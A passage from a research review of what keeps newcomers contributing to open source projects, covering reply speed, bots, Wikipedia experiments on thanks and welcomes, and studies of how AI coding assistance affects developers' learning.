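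Of the 7,042 contributors with a stalled pull request, 39.56% sent another pull request to the same project. Rahman and colleagues suggest that stalling may discourage people, but they did not compare this group with contributors whose pull requests did not stall. The figure is not obviously low, since only 43.4% of contributors contributed more than once in the median conventional project that Ouf, Mohamed and Guizani analysed. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the stalled group includes some established contributors, who would normally return more often.

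The share of first-time contributors who return also varies widely by project, from 21.3% in gRPC, a system that lets programs call each other over a network, to 78.7% in the software behind the Wikia site. Some of this variation probably reflects why people contributed. The conda-forge repository where people submit recipes for new software packages has one of the lower rates, 31.4%. Someone who wants only one package added has little reason to come back, even if the reviewers treat them well.

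### How fast the reply comes, and from whom

Researchers who measure response speed have to decide whether to count replies from bots. Hasan, Macedo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Time to First Response In GitHub Pull Requests*, began with 1.6 million closed pull requests that had comments, and found that 80% got a first reply within a day. Of those same-day replies, 40% came within ten minutes. They read a sample of 50 replies sent within ten minutes and found that 35 came from bots, including some that ask for a signed licence agreement.

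Hasan and colleagues separated human from bot replies in 111,094 pull requests from ten popular projects, with data up to mid-2019. They then checked whether each author opened another pull request by June 2020, which allowed at least a year of follow-up. Getting a human reply within one day, rather than later, correlated with a higher likelihood that newcomers would contribute again. But the study excluded pull requests that never received a human reply, so it can't show what happens to newcomers who hear only from a machine, which is the case that matters most for AI co-maintainers.

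Bots already reply first in many projects. Vaccargiu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Bot Participation and Emotional Influence in Open-Source Development*, studied ten projects connected with Ethereum, a blockchain platform. The median first reply to a pull request took 34 minutes from a bot and 15.6 hours from a human. When both replied, the bot came first in 70.1% of cases, ranging from 31.8% in one project to more than 97% in another. CHAOSS, a project that defines measures of the health of open source communities, advises leaving out automated replies when measuring genuine engagement. Otherwise, a project could report a first response time of seconds even if its newcomers wait days for a reply from a person.

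The pattern is reversed for issues. In the same ten projects, humans took a median of four days to reply to an issue, while bots took about 60 days because many of them existed to close old reports. An AI co-maintainer that answers new issues would therefore make more difference to people who report bugs than an AI reviewer would to people who send patches.

According to Legay and colleagues, Zhou and Mockus found that a too-rapid reply to an issue, often a negative one, reduced a newcomer's chances of becoming a long-term contributor. They treated such replies as evidence of low attention. For example, a maintainer who closes a report as a duplicate thirty seconds after it arrives has hardly looked at it. The finding on issues seems to conflict with the finding that a human reply to a pull request within a day is a good sign. The two are consistent if speed mostly reflects how much thought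 somebody gave to the contribution. A reply within a day would then come from a maintainer who cares enough to look soon, and an extremely fast one from a maintainer who barely looked.

### What the reply contains

Far less is known about content. *Does the First-Response Matter for Future Contributions?* (Assavakamhaenghan, Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues, 2021) is the study designed to examine it most directly. It is a registered report, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before they run the main analysis. The team planned to test whether the tone and speed of the first reply predict whether a first-time contributor stays in the conversation, and then whether that conversation predicts later contributions. The report has only preliminary data, from 20 projects in npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages.

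Of the 43,398 pull requests studied, 12,003 were first contributions to the project, and 71.1% of these received a reply. Software that scores text from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive) rated most of the replies neutral. An AI co-maintainer could reply to the first contributions that went unanswered.

The scores are also a crude measure. Phrases typical of the most negative replies included "wrong branch" and "odd whitespace changes". A maintainer who points out the wrong branch may be brusque, or may be giving a newcomer the help she needs. A study that relied on such scores would count useful corrections as hostility.

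Vaccargiu and colleagues also measured tone, using a model that sorts text into 27 emotions. They compared the human comments before and after a bot's comment in the same discussion. The later comments were less neutral, with more gratitude, admiration and optimism, and less confusion. This doesn't show that the bots caused the change, because people in these projects commented mostly when a discussion opened and again shortly before it closed, when they would normally thank each other. The next section covers experiments that avoid this problem by varying thanks or welcome directly.

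### Promising newcomers get better replies

All of these comparisons are weakened because maintainers choose whom to answer first and how much effort to put into the reply, and they have good reason to favour people who look likely to stay. A clear description, a tidy patch and a polite question suggest a committed and skilled contributor, and also make the pull request easier to review. Such a contributor would probably have returned more often than average even after a slow and grudging reply.

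Khatoonabadi, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the First Response Latency of Maintainers and Contributors in Pull Requests*, provide direct evidence of this favouritism, or at least of its results. They trained models on 20 popular projects to predict how quickly a maintainer would reply to a pull request. Contributors got faster replies if the project had accepted most of their earlier patches, or if they had answered promptly themselves. A complete newcomer has no such history, but concise descriptions, which maintainers can see on a first pull request, also attracted quicker replies.

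Merge rates show the same problem. Legay and colleagues found that Ansible accepted 54.2% of first pull requests, but 80.0% of the first fifty from contributors who sent at least fifty. Part of the difference must be learning, and maintainers may also come to trust people they know. But the second group excludes everyone who left before their fiftieth pull request, and those people may have been less skilled from the start.

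An invented example shows how large an effect selection alone could produce. Suppose 1,000 newcomers arrive, 200 of them committed and 800 casual. Whatever the maintainers do, 60% of the committed newcomers and 10% of the casual ones will return. Maintainers reply within a day to 80% of the committed newcomers, because their patches are better, and to 40% of the casual ones.

| | Committed | Casual | Total | Return | Share who return |
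|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply within a day | 160 | 320 | 480 | 96 + 32 = 128 | 26.7% |
| Slower reply | 40 | 480 | 520 | 24 + 48 = 72 | 13.8% |

In this example, newcomers who get a fast reply return almost twice as often, and their odds of returning are about 2.3 times as high, even though reply speed has no effect on anyone. Zhou and Mockus found a smaller difference, a doubling of the odds, for newcomers who got an issue fixed. I don't think selection explains their whole result, since their regression included other measures of involvement, but the size of the association does not rule that out.

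### Designs that deal with selection

Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. The simplest is to adjust for whatever the records show about a contributor, as the regressions above do. This works only for differences that appear in the records, and a newcomer's intention to stay usually doesn't appear there until she has stayed.

Smirnova, Reitzig and Alexy (2021), in *What makes the right OSS contributor tick?*, measured contributors' skill outside the project. They matched GitHub accounts with accounts on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and used the answers as a sign of ability. With almost 50,000 monthly observations of contributors in projects, they found that highly skilled developers put in more effort when a project gave faster feedback and accepted more outside contributions. Good treatment by a project can't have produced the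 skill a contributor showed elsewhere, so this is a better measure than the contributor's record within the project.

Smirnova and colleagues expected this result because skilled people have more alternatives and care more about seeing their code merged than about learning from comments. They measured effort per month, not retention. They also say they can't fully separate a project's effect on contributors from contributors' choice of project, since skilled developers may seek out responsive projects.

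Another approach compares the same person across different projects. *Building Digital Societies as Ecosystems* (Gomez Tejeiro, Chataing and colleagues, 2026) studied 464 cybersecurity projects with data up to May 2022, and used an algorithm to sort the projects and their contributors into communities that work together. Projects accepted pull requests from outside their community 20.8 percentage points less often than those from inside it. The regressions then used fixed effects for author and project, which remove anything constant about a person, such as general ability, or about a project, such as strictness.

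After this adjustment, a contributor who already had the right to change a project's code had 2.3 times the odds of getting a pull request merged there, and the merge took 66% less time. Experience in many other communities gave no advantage. Recognition earned in one project therefore doesn't seem to carry over to another. However, fixed effects don't remove differences specific to one pairing of contributor and project. A programmer may fit one project especially well, and its maintainers may have given her access for that reason. The outcome measured is again merging, so this is only indirect evidence about whether contributors stay.

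Ouf and Guizani (2026), in *Same Project, Different Start*, used a third method, matching, to study retention itself. They paired 2,001 newcomers who joined through an organised event with 2,001 who joined the same 330 projects on their own. The events included Google Summer of Code, which gives newcomers mentors for about three months, and Hacktoberfest, which rewards people for sending pull requests in October. The study counted contributors as gone after more than five months without activity. The event newcomers stayed for a median of 8.2 months, compared with 4.8 for the others, and 12.1% of them became core contributors, compared with 9.6% of the others.

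The study matched mentored newcomers with unmentored ones who had made similar numbers of commits. Newcomers make all their commits after joining, so the mentoring may have affected the numbers used for matching. The matching also can't account for the fact that mentoring programmes choose their participants. The study included only people with at least three commits, so it left out one-time contributors, whose departure would be most useful to explain.

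Mentored newcomers in the study had the steadiest start, with 68.9% active throughout their first twelve weeks compared with 19.0% of those who joined on their own. But their median stay was only 5.9 months, and the programme itself covers about half of that. Ouf and Guizani suggest that many mentees depend on their mentor and drift away when the support ends. If so, a mentor's attention keeps newcomers active while it lasts, but even three months of it often doesn't lead them to stay.

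The day a newcomer submits a pull request might offer a cleaner test of whether slow replies discourage them from returning. Khatoonabadi and colleagues found that maintainers reply faster to pull requests that arrive earlier in the week. Newcomers who submit on a Tuesday probably differ little in commitment from those who submit on a Friday, but the Friday group is more likely to wait over a weekend for a reply. If the Friday newcomers returned less often, the delay would be a plausible cause. Weekend submissions would be less useful because they are more likely to come from hobbyists. None of the studies in this section compares return rates by weekday.

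### What to expect from instant replies

An AI co-maintainer can answer every newcomer within minutes, including those who now get no answer. The effect on retention depends on why newcomers who get fast replies return more often. In the invented example above, 200 of the 1,000 newcomers (20%) return. If speed caused the whole gap between the two groups, giving everyone a fast reply would raise this to 26.7%. If selection caused the gap, the figure would stay at 20% and the project would gain at most some goodwill.

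Speed might matter in itself because a newcomer who hears back the same afternoon still remembers her code and may still have time to revise it. She also learns quickly about a missing test or a failing check, and failing checks are a common reason for giving up. An agent that explains or fixes the failure could get more first patches merged. That may be important because the share of newcomers' pull requests that projects merge has been falling since 2023.

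Alternatively, a reply may matter because somebody chose to write it. Maintainers have little time, so when one replies to a stranger's patch, he shows that he thinks the patch is worth having and that the contributor might have a place in the project. An agent's reply takes the project almost no effort and goes to every contributor, so it can't show this. On this account, an instant reply does no harm if a maintainer still follows up, but it could do harm if he sees that the agent has answered and moves on. Gomez Tejeiro and colleagues make a related point about the slow and contested reviews that outsiders face. Contributors build relationships during these reviews that make later work easy, so removing the friction without keeping the relationships could also remove what makes later work easy. They did not test any such change.

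More comments could also be a burden. Difficulty with maintainers' comments was the leading reason for abandoned pull requests in *On Wasted Contributions*, and an agent can easily produce a long list of requests. Helping with stalled pull requests is a more promising use. An agent could work out who needs to act next and remind them, and it could help an author with a dependency that won't install. It couldn't give the final approval that 14.4% of the stalled code discussions were waiting for, unless the project had authorized it to merge.

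Experience with earlier bots doesn't settle which account is right. Bots have sent the first reply to a large share of pull requests for years, and newcomers still leave in large numbers, so a fast automatic message is clearly not enough by itself to keep them. But most of those messages were about licences and test results, while a language model can discuss the patch. To separate the two accounts, a study would have to record who replied as well as when, and compare newcomers who heard from an agent and then a person with those who heard only from an agent. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that human pull requests rose in the month after projects adopted an AI reviewer and later fell below those of a control group. This is a first hint, but the figures cover all human contributors and don't show whether newcomers returned.

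## Field experiments on welcome and thanks, and the record of earlier bots

Random assignment avoids the problem that promising newcomers attract better replies. If chance decides who gets a thank-you or an invitation, both groups will have about the same mix of committed and casual people, so a gap in return rates too large to be random must come from the treatment. Several experiments of this kind have taken place on Wikipedia, whose editors, like many open source contributors, are volunteers who often work under pseudonyms and leave early. The site also keeps a dated record of each editor's actions.

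### Awards and thanks

*Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production* (Restivo and van de Rijt, 2012) tested the effect of the barnstar, a small award that one Wikipedia editor posts on another's page. The study took 200 of the most active 1% of editors on English Wikipedia, none of whom had ever received a barnstar, gave one to a random half, and followed everyone for 90 days. Relative to each person's output in the month before, the median recipient did 60% more editing than the median member of the control group. Fourteen people in the control group stopped editing, compared with five recipients. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 100 people, and the study covered only editors who already did much of the work. It suggests that thanks could help a project keep its maintainers, but provides little evidence about how to find new ones.

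The best evidence on newcomers comes from German-language Wikipedia, where Gallus ran an award scheme for eleven months from September 2012 (*Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, 2017). Each month, about 3,000 people made their first edit to an article. Software selected those who had edited at least twice, with five days or more between their first and last edits, and a check of each remaining account removed vandals, advertisers and duplicates. Of the roughly 370 people left, 150 were chosen at random to receive an award called the Edelweiss with Star. The award appeared on each recipient's discussion page, and the recipients' pseudonyms went on a public list.

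In the month after the award, 42% of the 1,617 recipients were active, compared with 35% of the 2,390 people in the control group, so about one award in fourteen kept someone active who would otherwise have been inactive. The gap was smaller when only edits to articles were counted (36% against 32%), but recipients remained more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters. The experiment did not include one-time contributors, because everyone in it had already come back at least once.

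The award carried no money, and a prize given to a pseudonym doesn't help a career, so career concerns, one half of Lerner and Tirole's signalling incentive, can't explain the result. Gallus suggests that recipients came to see themselves as members of the community, and perhaps cared about their standing in it. Recipients didn't know they had been chosen at random. The award's page named respected Wikipedians who backed the scheme, and the message mentioned more than 4,000 newcomers that month, so a recipient would naturally conclude that somebody had noticed her work. This fits the idea that a reply matters because a person chose to write it, although here it was enough for recipients to believe that a person had chosen them.

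Researchers at Cornell University tested the private "thanks" that one editor can send another for an edit. The experiment covered 15,558 newcomers and experienced contributors to the Arabic, German, Persian and Polish Wikipedias, according to Nieman Lab. As Bayer (2020) explains in *Receiving thanks increases retention, but not the time contributed to Wikipedia*, software first looked for edits that seemed well-meant and harmless. The researchers then divided the editors at random and showed the test group's edits to 334 experienced volunteers, who decided whether to send thanks. Being thanked made people more likely to stay but did not increase the time they gave. An earlier study without random assignment had found a strong positive link between thanks and short-term activity, as one would expect if good editors attract thanks.

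The same team also randomly assigned experienced editors either to review other people's work and thank four of them or to do routine tasks. Sending thanks had no detectable effect on the senders' later activity or on how positive they felt about contributing. In the accompanying survey, editors who spent more time mentoring reported feeling more emotionally drained. That is only a correlation, but if it holds for maintainers, an AI co-maintainer that took over some of the coaching might reduce their emotional strain as well as save them time.

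### Welcome messages, tutorials and suggested tasks

A friendly message sent to everybody seems to do much less. The Cornell researchers sent automated welcomes on French Wikipedia in an experiment with 57,084 new accounts. *Welcome messages fail to improve newbie retention* (Bayer, 2021) reports no significant effect on whether people edited within a week or on the time they spent. A version that invited the newcomer to contact a human mentor did no better. An effect as large as the seven points in the German experiment would almost certainly have shown up in a sample of that size.

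Inviting newcomers to a help forum has a better record, though a disputed one. At the Teahouse, a forum on English Wikipedia, experienced volunteers answer newcomers' questions politely and promptly. Meta-Wiki's *Teahouse long term new editor retention* (2015) describes how a bot invited 11,674 people who had registered within the past 48 hours and already made at least five edits, while 3,092 similar people got no invitation. The researchers planned six comparisons, based on whether people had made at least one edit, or at least five, in each of three later periods. In the preliminary results, two comparisons favoured the invited group at the 5% significance level (p = 0.048 and 0.031), and in those two periods invitees were over 10% more likely to have stayed.

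Six independent tests of a useless treatment would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. The Cornell team raised this problem when they suggested that the Teahouse finding might be a false positive. However, the comparisons mostly pointed the same way, and *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention* (Morgan and Halfaker, 2018) reports higher retention for both more and less active newcomers, over both short and long periods. A modest benefit seems more likely than none.

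Teaching people the rules has had disappointing results. The Wikipedia Adventure was a game that taught new editors to cite sources, write neutrally and talk to other editors. Players liked it and said they had learned from it. But Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia* reports an experiment with 1,967 new accounts in which an invitation to play had no significant effect over six months on how much people edited, how much they joined discussions or how well their edits survived. Only 386 of the 1,751 people invited played any of the game. If playing had raised activity by 20%, the invited group as a whole would have been only about 4% more active, a difference too small to detect with a control group of 216. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of the invitation, but the game may still have a moderate effect on those who play it.

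The closest parallel to good first issues is Wikipedia's Newcomer Homepage, which offers new editors tasks marked easy, medium or hard, from fixing typos to expanding short articles. An early trial on four Wikipedias found gains in retention and activity. Bayer (2024) reports in *"Newcomer Homepage" feature mostly fails to boost new editors* that a much larger later trial, on 27 Wikipedias, did not confirm these gains. The odds of making an edit within a day of registering rose by 1%, but there was no difference in retention, in the number of edits or in the share of edits that other editors rejected. The page seemed to help people who had not registered in order to contribute, and to distract people who were already contributing. An AI co-maintainer that matches newcomers with a suitable first issue, as Apache Magpie's instructions provide for, may therefore bring in more first patches but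 not more contributors who stay.

Awards and thanks went to people who had already done acceptable work, and came, or seemed to come, from somebody who had looked at it. The French welcomes were form letters sent to new accounts, whatever their owners had done. The awards and thanks may have worked better because encouragement comes too early for someone who has not yet tried anything, or because people can recognize a form letter. Someone who opens a first pull request is more like the German award winners than the French newcomers, because she has finished a piece of work and is waiting to hear what somebody thinks of it. English Wikipedia publishes nearly every edit at once, and other editors remove it later if necessary, while a pull request sits idle until someone responds. German Wikipedia is closer to open source, because established editors must approve a newcomer's edits before the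 public can see them. Silence probably discourages people more when their work is waiting for approval, so a reply could matter more in open source than the experiments on English Wikipedia suggest.

### Wikipedia's automated gatekeepers

Wikipedia is also the nearest precedent for using software to receive newcomers. Its popularity grew rapidly in 2005, and volunteers coped by writing programs to remove common vandalism, according to the University of Minnesota's *Wikipedia inadvertently causing its own decline in participation*. Some were fully automatic bots, while others, such as Huggle and Twinkle, let a person undo an edit and send its author a ready-made warning with a click. The number of active editors began to fall in 2007.

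Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, argue that the two developments are connected. According to a summary by Governance Across Borders, *Algorithmic Bureaucracy as an Explanation for Wikipedia's Editor Decline* (2013), they found that the share of desirable newcomers had not changed since 2006, but that experienced editors and their tools rejected more of those newcomers' work. This counts against the explanation that Wikipedia had begun to attract worse newcomers. Fewer newcomers stayed, and Halfaker and colleagues attribute this partly to the stricter rejection of edits and the algorithmic tools that carried it out. They add that Wikipedia's written rules had hardened, and that newcomers in particular could no longer change them.

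In *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic*, Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues (2012) classified 6.82 million first messages to Wikipedia editors and found that by 2011 at least 80% came from a bot or a semi-automated tool. In 2008, 211 people sent over half of the first messages to new editors. The software let a small group handle a large volume of contributions, and many newcomers' first contact with the community was a warning from it.

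Still, the historical record can't show how much of the decline the tools caused. They spread in the same years that vandalism grew, the rules multiplied and the easy topics ran out. Gallus notes that new editors increasingly had to fit their work into an existing article and defend it to people who had watched over it for years. Other websites also competed for editors' spare time. Since these changes overlapped on a single site, comparing early and late years can't separate their effects. Wikipedia also might not have kept more editors without the tools, since people leave sites that fill up with spam.

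Experiments on the wording of the warnings give stronger evidence of cause and effect. For about two weeks in 2011, Geiger and colleagues set Huggle and Twinkle to send one of three messages, chosen at random, when an editor's work was undone. The standard message was impersonal and told the recipient to practise on a test page, explain their edits and read an introduction. The second kept those instructions but had a friendlier opening, named the person who had undone the edit and invited questions. The third was equally personal but dropped the instructions. The analysis covers only the 2,451 of 4,512 recipients who opened their message within a month.

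The friendly message with instructions did worse than the cold standard one on short-term retention. The friendly message without instructions made no general difference to retention, but it did help people who had never had a message before. For them, the regression implies that the odds of staying were about 1.9 times as high as after the standard message for registered newcomers, and about 1.4 times as high for unregistered editors, who were the majority. The message without instructions also led more registered editors to write back to the person who had rejected their work. The instructions achieved little, as only 16 of the readers ever edited the test page. The message without instructions also had an extra line saying that people like the reader write Wikipedia, which may explain part of its effect.

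*Etiquette in Wikipedia* (Faulkner, Walling and Pinchuk, 2012), a follow-up, reported larger gains on much weaker evidence. It tested shorter, friendlier Huggle warnings and concluded that easy changes of wording substantially increase newcomers' activity. The main comparisons had only 26 to 44 people in each group. Activity was measured over three days because that period often showed the largest effect, which tends to exaggerate results. Together, the two experiments support only the conclusion that the wording of a rejection affects what some newcomers do in the following days. Neither followed people long enough to show whether kinder warnings would have slowed the loss of editors.

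### Rule-based bots in software projects

Bots in open source mostly handle code and less often warn or reject people. Shi and Gong (2026), in *When Bots Join the Team*, review three studies by Wessel and colleagues. The 2018 study found no consistent gains in measures of collaboration after projects adopted bots. The 2021 study found that developers often experienced bot activity as disruptive noise. The 2022 study, which Shi and Gong call the most rigorous causal work to date, found that code review bots shortened the time to merge a pull request but also reduced human communication on it.

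A drop in human comments may be harmless, since a maintainer need not point out missing tests if a bot already has. But newcomers become known to a project through such exchanges, so the same drop could slow their progress toward becoming core contributors. The effect depends on whether the lost comments were between established contributors or between newcomers and maintainers.

Shi and Gong looked for such social effects in 2,991 GitHub projects, which they followed for two years before and after each project's first sustained use of a bot. Their score for repeated collaboration excludes bots and averages two measures: the overlap between the people active in one month and those active in the previous three, and the share of that month's people who remain active three months later. From the year before adoption to the year after, the average score rose from 0.22 to 0.40. The rate of conflict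 cascades, chains in which contributors overwrite one another's recent lines of code, fell from 0.64 to 0.23 per active contributor per month. Both measures changed abruptly in the month the bot arrived. Shi and Gong conclude that a predictable participant with a stable name can strengthen a community's habits of working together.

Shi and Gong had no comparison group of projects without bots, so they call the results precisely timed associations. Conflict had been rising before adoption, and if projects install a bot when conflict is at its worst, it would tend to fall anyway. Shi and Gong reply that conflict fell below its earlier level and stayed there, but concede they can't rule out a change of maintainer or of rules in the same month.

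A simpler possibility is that some projects became active and set up a bot in the same month, which would cause a sudden jump in collaboration whatever the bot did. The rate of cascades per active person can't be calculated where nobody was active, and in the paper's own figures it is missing for 607 of 2,990 projects in the year before adoption, against 122 in the year after. So about a fifth of the projects were apparently dormant or not yet under way for the whole year before adoption. The comparison of cascades leaves these projects out, but the comparison of collaboration scores includes them.

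The collaboration score has another weakness for studying future maintainers, because it rises when newcomers stop coming. Suppose a project has five regulars who are active every month, and its one-time contributors fall from five a month to one.

| | Five one-time contributors a month | One a month |
|---|---|---|
| People active this month | 10 | 6 |
| People active in the previous three months | 20 | 8 |
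| Overlap (people in both ÷ people in either) | 5 ÷ 25 = 0.20 | 5 ÷ 9 = 0.56 |
| Share still active three months later | 5 ÷ 10 = 0.50 | 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83 |
| Score (average of the two) | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The score doubles even though the project has lost four fifths of its newcomers. It is unknown whether this happened in the real projects, but a higher score is equally consistent with a closed group and a thriving one. Counts of first-time contributors before and after adoption would show which it was.

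Shi and Gong's sample also contains few of the bots that newcomers are most likely to notice. Dependabot, which proposes dependency updates, was the adopted bot in 1,200 of the projects. Only 60 projects (2%) began with a bot that greets people, manages labels or closes inactive discussions. For closing bots, the study of stalled pull requests by Rahman, Akter and colleagues found a return rate of about 40%, but all 19 of its projects used such a bot, so it has no comparison rate for projects without one.

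### From form letters to individual replies

One fault of Wikipedia's tools is that their templates can't tell a careless vandal from a careful beginner who missed a rule. An agent built on a language model often can, and it can also refer to what the newcomer did. Geiger and colleagues cite earlier work by Choi and others in which personalised invitations to join a group of Wikipedia editors recruited and kept more people than standard ones. However, veterans had picked out the recipients of the personalised invitations as promising, so the invitations differed in more than their wording.

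The 2011 warnings suggest that a warm tone won't make up for a list of chores, which is what automated reviews of a first pull request tend to be. An agent might do better to fix small defects itself, or to raise only the defect that blocks the merge, and leave the newcomer with a question that a person will answer.

Recognition is harder to automate. The German award was scarce and appeared to come from people who had judged the work, whereas an agent can praise everybody. Agents posting under maintainers' names might restore the effect, but only until contributors found out. After that, contributors might doubt even the thanks that a maintainer had written. The automation with the best results on Wikipedia relied on people for the final step. In the thanks experiment, software found the good edits and volunteers decided whom to thank. At the Teahouse, a bot sent the invitations and volunteers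 answered the questions. An AI co-maintainer could similarly tell a maintainer which newcomer deserves ten minutes of attention that week.

Shi and Gong's case for bots applies less easily to AI agents. It rests on predictability, because contributors learn what Dependabot will do and plan around it. Shi and Gong expect an automated participant's value to a community to depend on whether it has a stable name and addresses people directly, not on its intelligence, but they call the extension to AI agents conjecture. A language model may be harder to predict because it may raise different objections to two similar patches. It also writes more of the discussion than a dependency bot does, so the decline in human comments that Wessel and colleagues found could be larger.

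Agents make the missing experiment in open source easier to run, since a project can instruct its agent to answer a random half of first pull requests and leave the rest to maintainers. A third group could get the agent's reply followed by a maintainer's. But a study needs about 750 newcomers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in retention from 35% to 42%, the size of the German effect. A project with 200 newcomers a year would need more than seven years to fill two groups, while forty such projects together could fill them in about ten weeks and then wait to see who returned. Detecting an effect of two percentage points would take about 9,000 newcomers in each group, which is more than most projects will ever have.

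## Experiments on what developers learn when AI does the work

Newcomers who keep contributing can become maintainers only if they learn the code well enough to judge other people's changes. Most experiments find that people learn less about code when AI helps them, but how much less depends heavily on how they use it.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who wrote Python at least once a week and had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program works on something else while it waits for a slow operation such as a download. Half of the developers, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o that had access to their code and could write the whole answer on request. Everyone had the written instructions and web search.

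The developers had 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Afterwards they took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio. They knew a quiz would follow, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, but they were also told to finish as fast as they could.

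The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). The time limit probably made the difference smaller, since four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did. On the quiz, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.010), or about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin give the figure as 17%. The score gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on code reading.

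Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI did better at debugging because they had more practice with errors. The median developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the median developer with AI ran into one. Some of the errors could be fixed only by understanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score.

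The participants resemble many newcomers to open source projects, who may be experienced programmers working in unfamiliar code. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic calls them mostly junior. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so general coding experience doesn't seem to protect people from learning less when they use AI.

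### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
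| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the 67% Anthropic gives for the group without AI. The twelve in the bottom three rows averaged 33%, so the lower-scoring half of the AI group seems to account for the whole loss. But people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with. The groups are also very small. People who retyped the assistant's code by hand did not score noticeably higher than those who pasted it, which suggests that thinking about the code matters more than time spent typing it.

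The bottom row is the closest to an AI co-maintainer reviewing a first pull request. The newcomer submits a patch, gets back a list of defects, fixes them and resubmits, perhaps without learning why any of them mattered. Four people are too few to show that this teaches badly, but the result is a reason for projects to test how their review agents phrase feedback. An agent that asked the newcomer why her date function fails in leap years would leave more of the thinking to her than one that supplied the corrected line.

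### Understanding one's own patch

Kubernetes closes a pull request if the contributor can't explain it. Several experiments measure roughly the same thing, whether people understand the code they have just produced. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some were randomly assigned an agent that edited their files directly. The others got a chatbot that could not see their code, helped only with syntax, and gave at most five lines of generic code at a time.

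The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. They then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. In a final task, everyone had to add features to their game with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did only slightly better, although they had started from better code.

Balepur and colleagues also report that agent users did worse on the final task after adjusting for the quality of the first version. That adjustment is hard to interpret because the agent was responsible for much of that quality, so a chatbot user whose first version was just as good was probably a stronger programmer. The unadjusted comparison suggests that agent users' lower understanding cancelled most of their early advantage, but not that it left them worse off on the next change.

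Students who knew more about web programming wrote better first versions with the chatbot, but not with the agent, which helped nearly everyone produce good ones. Prior knowledge still predicted how well students in both groups understood their code. A good first patch is therefore weaker evidence of its author's skill than it used to be, just as it is weaker evidence of her commitment.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short piece of code by hand and another with a chat assistant. The researchers then asked them, without warning, to find faults planted in both pieces and in a third that they had never seen.

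| Code | Share of planted faults found | Estimated time per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the assistant | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Hand-written code took about 25 minutes to produce and assisted code about 15, so the assistant saved far more time than the half minute that people later lost searching for faults. The difference in search time between hand-written and assisted code was also only just significant (p = 0.043). For a task this small, using the assistant looks worthwhile. In a large project, though, people may have to understand the same code many times over the years, and each person who does so loses that time again. The last row is also relevant to maintainers who merge patches that an agent wrote for somebody else, because they start from code they have never seen and may have nobody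 to ask who understands it.

Few experiments test participants again after a delay. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI help scored 89% on a coding assessment, compared with 69% for 26 students without it. But the unaided students did better on a quiz about the material, at the end of the session and again 48 hours later. The gap was the same size both times, so the AI group had learned less but did not forget faster. Twelve of the 29 could not recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the 26. The unaided students had also spent nearly twice as long on one task, so time may explain part of the difference. Better marks with AI help, such as those in *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025), don't show what students can do without it.

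### Contrary results, and tutors that hold back the answer

Some studies find no loss of learning. *It's Complicated* (2026), a study of AI feedback in a programming course, describes an experiment in which 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 practised with or without an AI code generator. The generator helped during practice, and the groups did not differ significantly in overall correctness on tests without it, immediately or a week later. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in understanding whether or not they worked with AI. If it split them into two groups, it would more likely than not have missed an effect the size of Shen and Tamkin's. The beginners in the first experiment also differ greatly from developers joining a project.

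A project that wants to avoid the loss could have its agent explain things but not write the patch. Balepur and colleagues' chatbot worked much like this, and its users understood their code far better than the agent users did. But the study had no group without AI, so it can't show that such a tutor teaches better than documentation and a search engine. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. On this evidence, a tutor that doesn't give the answer prevents the loss but adds little or no learning compared with working without AI.

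People may not accept such a tutor either. Balepur and colleagues asked the chatbot users what they would want for new tasks. The users rated the agent 3.9 out of 5 and the chatbot 2.7, and one called the chatbot "totally useless". A project can decide what its own agent will do for newcomers, but it can't stop them from using a different one.

### A wider range of languages

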